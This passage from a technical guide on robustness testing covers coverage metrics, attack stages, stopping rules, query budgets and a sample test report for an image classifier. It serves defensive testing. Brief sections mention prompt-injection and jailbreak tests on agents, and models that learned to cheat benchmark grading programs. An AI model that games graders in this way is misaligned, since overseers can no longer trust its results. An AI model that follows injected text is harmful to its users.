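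In one example from Chen and colleagues, changing only the skin colour made the classifier miss a pair of glasses. They found dependences like this in highly accurate models. Convolutional networks tended to rely on local cues, such as features that often appear together, while the transformers they tested relied more on the surroundings.

The tool complements an attack well because it produces findings an engineer can act on, such as "the model relies on eyebrows". These findings are less certain than an attack's because the generator does not separate features perfectly and the vision-language model may misjudge what changed. The tool also counts a shift in the score as a failure even when the final label remains correct. People therefore need to check a sample of the results.

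### Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

Software engineers have long measured tests by the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run, because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes how researchers adapted this idea to neural networks. Almost every input to a network passes through almost every unit, so there is no real equivalent of a line that never runs. Researchers therefore measure how strongly each unit responds.

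**Neuron coverage** is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Suppose four units have these outputs, and the threshold is 0.5:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Picture B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Together, the pictures activate three of the four units, so neuron coverage is 75%. The formula printed in ETSI (2024) counts a unit only if *every* test input activates it, which would give 25% here. Under that formula, adding tests could never raise coverage, so a tester should check which version a tool uses.

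Other measures divide the outputs more finely. K-multisection coverage splits the range that each unit covered during training into k equal parts and counts the parts that the tests reach. If unit 1 ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 5, pictures A and B reach two of its five parts. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs above or below the training range. Top-k coverage counts the units that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. ETSI compares the k-multisection parts to the groups of equivalent inputs that software testers use, but notes that the parts have no meaning of their own. No specification requires a network to behave differently when a unit's output crosses from one part to the next, such as from 0.39 to 0.41 in the example above.

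**Surprise adequacy** measures how much a test input differs from the training data, as the network represents it. The tester records the outputs of a chosen set of units, called the activation trace. The distance-based version first finds the nearest training trace from the class that the model predicted, at a distance a. It then measures the distance b from that training trace to the nearest one of another class. The score is

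surprise = a / b.

If a is 2 and b is 8, the score is 0.25. If a rises to 6, the score is 0.75, so the input is less familiar and may be closer to another class. A second version, which takes more computing, estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one and assigns a higher score where they are sparse.

These scores can help a team choose which unlabelled pictures people should label. They do not show that the model's answer is wrong, because the model may still label a very unusual picture correctly.

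### Whether coverage predicts robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested the assumption that networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, which gave them 100 networks in total. They then compared eight coverage measures with estimates of robustness, including CLEVER, which estimates a lower limit on the boundary distance.

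Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with CLEVER, with Kendall's rank correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. If there are no ties, the network with higher coverage was the less robust one in about 58% to 65% of the pairs compared. One measure had a weak positive correlation on CIFAR-10. Increases in coverage after retraining did not go with increases in robustness.

ETSI cites this study and concludes that coverage metrics "should not be used solely". That advice is sound, but the study is narrower in scope than its title suggests. In the main comparison, Dong and colleagues ran the same test pictures through every network, so the differences in coverage came from the networks and not from the quality of the tests. The comparison therefore does not show whether tests with higher coverage find more faults in a given network, which is what a tester needs to know. The retraining experiment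 comes closer to addressing this, but its new pictures came from ordinary attacks and were not designed to raise coverage. The results also varied with network design, and one family of networks often showed the opposite pattern to the others.

Kim and colleagues object to using adversarial examples to judge coverage measures at all. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug has lower coverage than a broad set of tests that all pass, and nobody considers that a flaw in the measure. They also value perturbations that move an image towards the decision boundary without changing its label, because these cases may fail after the next round of training.

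This is a fair reply to the correlation studies, but testers still need some other evidence that a coverage figure helps them find problems. Kim and colleagues mention one promising metric, Input Domain Coverage, which measures combinations of features in the *inputs* and correlates strongly with finding faults.

Kim and colleagues also criticize newer internal measures. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, rises with the spread of the units' outputs and with how strongly they vary together. Suppose two tests make a unit output +10 and −10, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the original tests are still included. Yuan and colleagues tried to fix this by updating the score only when it would rise, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if the larger outputs come first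 and 62.5 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester cannot know how much remains uncovered.

### BayesWarp: more failures with lower neuron coverage

*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, June 2026) presents BayesWarp, a tool that searches for failures without trying to raise coverage. It finds the regions of a picture that most affect the model's answer and lays a coarse grid over them. A statistical model then predicts which changes to the grid are likely to lead towards another label, and the tool tries the most promising or most uncertain changes. BayesWarp targets each wrong class in turn to avoid repeatedly finding the same mistake.

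Duan and colleagues started from 100 correctly classified pictures per dataset and allowed 10,000 changes to each. The table compares one version of BayesWarp with whichever competing method found more failures on the same network. The competing methods guide their searches with signals from the network's units. The failure counts are rounded averages over five runs.

| Network | Tool | Neuron coverage | Top-k coverage | Failures |
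|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | SUNTest | 70.9% | 23.7% | 1,600 |
| LeNet-5, digits | BayesWarp | 59.5% | 38.6% | 3,800 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | NSGen | 67.8% | 19.5% | 4,100 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | BayesWarp | 54.8% | 38.5% | 5,300 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | NSGen | 40.8% | 10.0% | 4,400 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | BayesWarp | 29.7% | 20.3% | 5,600 |

On every network, BayesWarp found more failures but had lower neuron coverage. A team that chose its tool by neuron coverage would have picked the wrong one. Top-k coverage would have led to the right choice, so the result is evidence against plain neuron coverage but not against every internal measure. The tools also differ in many other ways, so the table cannot show how much of the gap in failures found comes from ignoring coverage.

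BayesWarp's failures were also generally more varied. On ResNet-18, they included an average of 8.3 of the nine possible wrong classes. The number of wrong classes is a rough measure of failure types, because one smudge could produce several wrong labels.

Some of the failures may not be faults. Duan and colleagues count any change of label as a failure, but did not ask people whether the altered pictures still showed the original object. An automatic comparison rated 71.3% of BayesWarp's failures as very similar to the original and 7.3% as clearly different. For NSGen, it rated 57.7% as very similar. BayesWarp also allows pixel values slightly outside the valid range, so some of its inputs may be impossible for a camera to produce.

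Another experiment replaced the guided search with random changes to the same regions, and the number of failures fell by 95%. On all six networks, the reported count is 5.0% of the original to the last printed digit. Independent measurements are unlikely to agree so exactly, so this comparison of random and guided search deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

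An average may hide rare but severe failures, and the worst case may be so unlikely that only an attacker would produce it. Several measures fall between the average and the worst case.

The simplest method is the **worst of k**, in which the tester draws k random perturbations and keeps the most harmful. ETSI describes it as a way to attack classifiers with rotations and shifts. For the tilted signs in stage three, the worst of ten random angles gives a failure rate of about 2.2%, compared with 0.24% for one random angle and 10% for a full search. The tester therefore has to report k with the result.

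Under **probabilistic robustness**, a picture instead passes if random perturbations change its label no more often than a set tolerance, such as 1% of the time. The 89.82% reported for a CIFAR-10 network in the opening section is a score of this kind. With a flat boundary and σ = 0.1, a picture passes at the 1% tolerance if its distance from the boundary is at least 0.23. Tightening the tolerance to 1 in a million raises the required distance only to 0.48. A picture can therefore meet a very strict probabilistic standard and still be vulnerable to a small attack. Testing to such a strict standard also requires far more samples, or a method such as multilevel splitting.

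In 2021, Leslie Rice and colleagues proposed a continuous scale based on the power mean of the loss:

M(q) = (average of L^q)^(1/q).

With q = 1, M(q) is the ordinary average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and M(q) approaches the worst case. Suppose 99% of perturbations give a loss of 0.1 and 1% give a loss of 5. Then M(1) is 0.15, M(2) is 0.51, M(10) is 3.2 and M(100) is 4.8. M(q) is hard to estimate because a sample of 100 perturbations has a 37% chance of missing the harmful 1%, which would make every estimate of M(q) 0.1.

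Fawzi and colleagues' measure combines chance and search in a different way. The tester picks a random set of directions and looks for the smallest failing perturbation within it. For a CIFAR-10 picture at a boundary distance of 0.5, the √(d/m) rule gives:

| Directions available to the search | Typical size of the smallest failing perturbation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7 |
| 31 (1%) | 5.0 |
| 307 (10%) | 1.6 |
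| 3,072 (all) | 0.5 |

An attacker who controls only 1% of the directions needs a perturbation ten times as large as full control would require, but it may still be hard to see in a large photograph. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this by adding an invisible mixture of copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a picture, which made a network label it "pineapple".

The right measure depends on what produces the disturbance. A tolerance suits sensor noise, which varies randomly from one picture to the next. If a user can retry many times, the worst of k results is closer to what will happen, where k is the number of attempts. If an attacker can search for inputs that cause failures, the system needs a stage-three test.

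### The stages side by side

| | Stage one: perturbation | Stage two: boundary probing | Stage three: attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Outputs; splitting also needs scores | Labels are enough, but gradients save queries | Anything from labels to all parameters, as the threat model allows |
| **Typical cost** | About 1,000 independent runs per condition for a 0.3% bound | About 10 queries for one line; often thousands for the nearest boundary point | Up to 7,566 queries per picture for AutoAttack; far more for some adaptive attacks |
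| **What a pass shows** | The failure rate is probably below a stated limit, for the tested distribution | The search found no boundary point within the required distance | This search found no failure within the budget |
| **What a failure shows** | An ordinary disturbance can cause errors, and roughly how often | The label changes at a known distance; people must decide whether that is a fault | A failing input exists within the attacker's limits |
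| **Covers best** | Likely inputs | Inputs near a change of label | The most harmful inputs of one specified kind |
| **Blind spots** | Rare failures, deliberate changes and conditions nobody listed | How often inputs near the boundary occur; failures far from the starting inputs | Everyday disturbances outside the budget; failures the search cannot reach |

ETSI's query-efficiency ratings are only a rough guide to how many queries an attack needs. ETSI rates seven of its eight black-box techniques "low", including Square Attack, which the text of the same report describes as highly query-efficient. A trial on 20 or 30 pictures from the tester's own data gives a better estimate.

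None of the stages is designed to cover the model's internal states. A team can record neuron coverage or surprise adequacy during any stage to find inputs the tests have missed, as long as it doesn't treat either metric as a measure of robustness.

### What all three stages miss

All three stages test a finished model by altering its inputs and checking for wrong outputs. They can therefore miss problems that began before the test or that do not produce wrong outputs.

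Poisoned training data is the clearest example of a problem that all three stages can miss. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a trained model from poisoning, in which the attacker inserts fake examples into the training data. Suppose someone adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square and labels them "speed limit 100". The classifier may learn this rule and still read every ordinary stop sign correctly. Fog and blur will not produce the square, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is too small to draw it. A sticker attack might find it by chance, but the tester would probably take it for an ordinary adversarial example. ETSI advises extending security tests to the training data, which means checking where the data came from and who could change it.

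**Privacy leaks** can occur without any wrong answers. A hospital's model could classify every patient correctly but be noticeably more confident about patients whose records were in its training data. An outsider might then work out that a particular person had been treated there. ETSI lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as security properties, but a count of misclassifications measures only integrity.

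**Faults in the rest of the system** can turn a correct label into a wrong action. The sign reader may correctly return "50" while the dashboard software displays it in the wrong unit. ETSI's methods test only the machine-learning component, and its report says integration with other components needs separate tests.

**The hardware** can change an answer even when the input stays the same. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order of additions can affect the total. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) showed that this variation alone can cause a misclassification, sometimes only once in a thousand or more identical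 runs. They estimate that ignoring such effects can make robustness look up to 4.6% higher than it is.

An attacker could also exploit the effect by running chosen calculations on the same processor. Shanmugavelu and colleagues used this method to push a linear classifier towards the answer they wanted at least 82.7% of the time. It worked only for inputs within a few billionths of the boundary at 64-bit precision, although lower precision widens the range. Most image classifiers face much larger risks from the perturbations in the three stages, but a tester who finds a picture very close to the boundary should still run it many times on the processor that the finished product will use.

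## Ordering the stages, deciding when to stop and reporting

Most teams lack the time and computing power to run every stage in full, so they have to choose what to run first, how long to search and what to leave out.

### The case for starting with cheap tests

Stage-one failures are the easiest to diagnose. If a classifier misreads blurred pictures, the engineers know what to investigate. But a failure after 100 attack steps could come from the model, a broken filter or a mistake in how the product resizes pictures. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open security project, recommends confirming that an agent's safeguards work under normal conditions before attacking them. Otherwise, a tester who sees a safeguard fail cannot tell whether the attack defeated it or it had never worked.

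An attack result also applies only to the version of the model that was attacked. If a team spends a week attacking a classifier and then finds that it cannot classify dim pictures, the team has to retrain it and repeat the attacks.

Stage two can reduce the work in stage three. If the tester measures boundary distances in the norm of the attack budget, any correctly labelled picture with a measured distance within the budget has already been attacked successfully. The tester can then attack the remaining pictures in order of distance, since those just outside the budget are the most likely to fail under a better search. That order suits a tester who needs only one failure. To estimate a failure rate without attacking every picture, the tester should attack a random sample instead.

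Some tools build this order in. Auto-ART, a test program by Talluri, runs two quick diagnostics before its main attacks and changes the attacks if the diagnostics show signs of gradient masking. It then compares the results with set thresholds and can send the results to the software that builds the product. Talluri's paper is a useful example of the design, but its timing figures contradict each other, so it is weak evidence of how much time the design saves.

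### The case for attacking first

An exposed system with a motivated attacker may need attack testing first. For attacks on a model's inputs, OWASP AI Exchange recommends almost the reverse of the three-stage order. The tester begins with attacks that use the model's parameters, if a real attacker could obtain them, then tries attacks that use only its outputs, then transfer attacks, and finally simple changes such as rotations or synonyms. The tester can skip the remaining steps after finding a feasible input with unacceptable consequences. Stopping there is efficient for deciding whether to release a system, but the team learns little about the other weaknesses it has to repair.

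Late attack testing also tends to have less influence. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, describes organisations that treat red teaming, in which people play the attacker, as "the last pass". Development is usually complete by then, so acting on the findings is expensive. In one case, the testing only checked for words on a list. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but a team close to launch has an obvious reason to keep the test narrow.

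Passing an early stage can also give false assurance. The CIFAR-10 network in the opening section did well under random noise, but its accuracy fell to zero under attack. A manager who saw only the first result might approve the network for release.

A short attack at the start avoids much of this conflict. Twenty PGD steps on 50 pictures take about 2,000 queries, the same as testing two stage-one conditions on 1,000 pictures. If the attack succeeds on most of the pictures and attackers can reach the system, the team should work on its defences first. If it succeeds on few, the tester can continue in the usual order, but a low success rate in such a short attack is not evidence of robustness.

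### Moving on, going back and ending the test

| Stage | Move on if | Go back if | End the test if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Every condition meets its threshold | A condition fails, or people cannot read the altered inputs | The model fails on unaltered inputs, or it passes and no attacker can reach it |
| Two | Every input has a distance or a recorded failed search | Clear inputs change label within the operating limits, or many searches fail | The distances already put robust accuracy below the requirement |
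| Three | The attack passes its own checks and the model meets the threshold; the next step is the report | The attack shows signs of weakness, or the model misses the threshold | Repeated repairs fail, so the system needs another safeguard or should not go into use |

The team may need to repair the model, the test or the specification, depending on the cause of a failure. A model repaired after stage three should go through stage one again, because a repair can damage ordinary performance. Adversarial training, for example, made several networks less accurate in fog.

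### Turning attacks into regression tests

Each confirmed failure can become a regression test, a stored case that the team reruns after every change. ETSI describes this practice for inputs on which two systems disagree. For a classifier, the tester saves the original picture, the altered file, the correct label and the budget. For an agent, the tester saves the user's request, the planted text, the available tools and the model's settings.

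OWASP AI Exchange also asks testers to report how often an attack on an agent succeeds. If an injection succeeded in 30% of runs, one clean run after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Nine clean runs in a row are better evidence, since they would happen only 4% of the time if the repair had changed nothing.

Testers need to confirm failures before storing them. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automatic test program that reported many successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). Most of the reported successes were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching judges catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 5% of attempts really succeed, about 14% of the flagged ones are real. If a second check with independent errors catches 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts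 2% of the rest, about 88% of the cases that pass both checks are real.

Rerunning stored attacks can show that an old failure has returned, but a repair may block only those attacks. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested defences for language models that assess notices to pilots about hazards. One defence used a screen that matched every attack in the first test set but none in a second set, which the team wrote after finalising the defences, so the second set was the better test. Another defence was an added instruction. On the second set, five commercial models each understated the danger in 2 to 11 of 40 cases without the instruction and in none with it. With no failures in 40 cases, the upper bound on each model's failure rate is still about 7%.

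Old attacks can also understate how vulnerable a repaired system is, because the tester designed them for the earlier version. *RATION* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, likewise warns that its comparison may have made other defences look stronger than they are, because the team optimised the attacks against RATION and replayed them unchanged against the others. According to *AutoDojo*, an attacker who meets a repaired defence can run the search again. After each repair, the tester should therefore replay the stored attacks and then start a new search with at least the original budget.

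The regression set needs ordinary inputs too. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), language models repaired grading programs that other models had learned to cheat. On one benchmark, the repairs blocked every cheat held back for testing, but Claude Opus 4.7's honest solutions then passed only 22% of the time. The team had checked the repairs against a reference solution that did not use the features the repairs disabled. A wider set of honest solutions would have exposed the problem.

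### Stopping rules

A **fixed query budget** is the simplest stopping rule. OWASP AI Exchange sets the limit at the most effort a relevant attacker would be able and willing to make. *RATION* allowed up to 200 runs of the agent for each task and stopped early if an attack succeeded. A fixed budget makes costs predictable, but the tester cannot know whether the next query would have found a failure.

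A limit on iterations can also favour defences that only slow attackers down. In tests by He et al., successful attacks on Qwen3-4B took a median of 19 iterations against their defence, RETA, and 11 against another defence. A limit of 15 would have missed at least half of the successes against RETA but at most half of those against the other defence. The exact gap means little, because there were only about seven successes against RETA and the attacks differ in what counts as an iteration.

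The tester can instead stop when **new failures level off**. *WM-Cov* (2026), which concerns simulated tests of self-driving software, stops when coverage growth, the number of new failure types and the width of the confidence interval for the failure rate all become small over a recent run of tests. The tester must also have tested every condition on a list. ETSI suggests that coverage measures can provide a stop condition, but neuron coverage alone would be a poor one because it is a weak guide to robustness.

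The Good–Turing estimate roughly measures the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If a tester has collected 200 failures and six types have appeared only once, the estimate is about 3%. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which uses the estimate to decide how often to restart a clustering program, warns that it is unreliable in small samples and may stop a search too early. For example, with 20 failures in four types, each seen several times, the estimate would be zero even if other types remained. The estimate also assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones, so it cannot predict what a different attack might find.

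The third rule is to stop when a **confidence bound** reaches the threshold. This works for random sampling but not for attack searches, and it is easy to misuse. Suppose a model must have a failure rate below 2% to pass, and its true rate is 2%. A planned test of 149 trials that allows no failures would wrongly pass it about 5% of the time. If the tester extends the test to 236 trials after a single failure, and still passes the model if no more occur, the overall chance of a wrong pass rises to 7.5%. Further extensions raise it again. The tester should fix the number of trials in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

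If the system must meet several requirements, the tester can also estimate how many violations remain hidden. Suppose there are ten violations and each random test has a 1% chance of exposing any given one. After 300 tests, each violation has about a 5% chance of remaining hidden, so the expected number still hidden is about 0.5. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) bases a stopping rule on this kind of estimate and lets the tester give more weight to safety requirements. The estimate counts violated requirements, not the range of conditions in which they fail, so hidden failures could still be common in use even when the estimate is low. The calculation also requires a minimum probability that a test will expose each violation, which the tester may not know.

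### Splitting five million queries

Suppose an online shop asks customers to upload photographs of damaged goods, and a classifier sorts the damage into ten classes. The tester has 1,000 labelled photographs and can make up to 5 million queries, counting each run of the model and each gradient computation as one query. The classifier labels 940 of the photographs correctly.

AutoAttack can take up to 7,566 queries per picture, so attacking all 940 could take 7.1 million. The tester therefore runs the cheaper stages first and divides the budget like this:

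| Work | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one: unaltered pictures and 25 conditions | 26,000 | 0.5% |
| Stage two: 210 queries for each of 940 pictures, plus 10,000 for each of 20 failed searches | 397,400 | 7.9% |
| Stage three: AutoAttack on 500 pictures | up to 3,783,000 | 75.7% |
| Stage three: adaptive attack on 100 pictures | 500,000 | 10.0% |
| Reserve for retesting | 293,600 | 5.9% |

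Stage one gets a small share because one run per picture is enough for a useful estimate under each condition. Stage two finds a label change within the attack budget for 440 of the 940 pictures, which leaves 500 for AutoAttack. If it had left 740, the tester could have attacked a random 500 of them and reported an estimate.

AutoAttack gets the largest share because every picture that survives uses the full number of queries. Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test, so the plan also includes an adaptive attack. The reserve covers replaying the stored failures, repeating stage one and running AutoAttack on about 35 pictures, but a major repair would need a new budget.

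Even a budget of 5 million queries does not cover every check in the earlier list for reviewers. Making 100,000 random draws for each of 100 surviving pictures would take 10 million queries, twice the budget. The tester therefore has to state in the report that they left this check out.

### How much of the work agents can do

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether agents could audit six medical prediction models, three for breast tumours and three for deaths in intensive care, by following a written specification. In each run, the agent could use up to 40 commands to write and run programs for four tests: a one-step gradient attack, a walk towards the decision boundary, an attempt to identify patients in the training data, and a check of the model's predicted probabilities. It then had to combine the results into a security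 score.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. Of GPT-4o's seven failed runs, five produced no report file, one produced an empty file and one got the final sum wrong. All 54 runs cost about $47, and Claude took roughly 25 minutes to audit all six models.

The study is good evidence that agents can carry out a well-specified test cheaply, but weak evidence that they can find weaknesses by themselves. The specification included pseudocode for every test, and the agents got full marks for matching the reference results, even where the reference attack might have been weak. Two tree-based models had a perfect score on the gradient attack. They had no usable gradients, so the attack relied on a substitute model. Eniolade acknowledges that the score could reflect either robust models or useless directions from the substitute.

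The boundary walk was also crude because it moved toward a single patient record of the opposite class. On the simplest breast-tumour model, it used an average of 97 of its 100 steps, which suggests the boundary was far away. Yet the one-step attack almost completely reversed the same model's ranking of patients by risk. A careful tester would investigate this contradiction before combining the two results into one score.

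*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) sets a harder task, in which agents have to break published defences against adversarial examples. An early version reports that its strongest agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 from real research code. In the conference version, a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research defences. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents recombined known ideas into language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

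The models in Eniolade's study and *AutoAdvExBench* are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results probably understate what agents can now do. A team that uses an agent should still test it on one model with a known weakness and another with a known robust accuracy. If the agent misses the weakness or reports a robust accuracy higher than the known value, its other results are unreliable.

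### Choosing and recording tools

Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 open-source robustness tools. Five were still active in January 2026: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. One was archived and 22 were inactive, including Foolbox, TextAttack, AutoAttack and CleverHans, the tool with the most GitHub stars in the study.

Trying a tool on a public model, as recommended under stage three, is a better check than the date of its last update. An inactive tool may still work well, although changes to the libraries it depends on can break it. An active project can also contain a weak attack. ART had far more contributors and activity than the other four active tools, yet its version of APGD scored only 26% in the comparison of attack software described earlier.

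The choice of tools also affects coverage. Only three of the 28 tools target large language models, and about 89% of the attacks the tools support alter the inputs to a finished model. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording each tool's repository, exact version, settings, supporting libraries and maintenance status, along with the date of the test.

### A model test report

Failed attacks belong in the report because they show how hard the tester tried. In *APEX* (2026), a team testing its own defence for agents tried the AutoDojo attack on one model and found it did little better than the original attacks. The team left the attack out of the main adaptive results but disclosed the attempt and limited the finding to that attack and model. Reporting the success rate and number of attempts would have helped readers judge whether the attack was strong enough.

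The report also needs to list what the tests did not cover. OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that results can depend on the testers, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

A report for the shop's classifier might look like this:

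| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Damage classifier 2.3, including the shop's resizing and compression. Test dates: 1 to 4 December 2026. |
| Threat model | The attacker has a copy of the model, wants any wrong label and can change every pixel by up to 8/255. |
| Tools | AutoAttack, with the exact version and settings on file. It reproduced the published score of a public model. |
| Stage one | 94.0% correct on unaltered pictures. The worst of 25 conditions was dim light with blur, at 88.8%. |
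| Stage two | The label changes within 8/255 for 440 of the 940 pictures first labelled correctly. |
| Stage three | AutoAttack broke 38 of the remaining 500, and an adaptive attack broke 3 of a random 100 survivors. Robust accuracy is at most 45.9%, and attacking all the survivors would probably lower it to about 45%. The requirement is 40%. |
| Failed attacks | The first adaptive attack broke none of 100 pictures with 1,000 queries each. Square Attack found no failures that the gradient attacks had missed. |
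| Compute | At most 4.7 million queries, with 0.3 million left for retesting. |
| Claims not supported | That robust accuracy is really above 40%, since a stronger attack could lower it. That the model resists larger changes, poisoned training data or privacy attacks. The tester did not run the full random-search check. |
| Decision and follow-up | An employee reviews every claim above €100. The team stores all 481 failing pictures as regression tests and runs a new attack search after every model update. |
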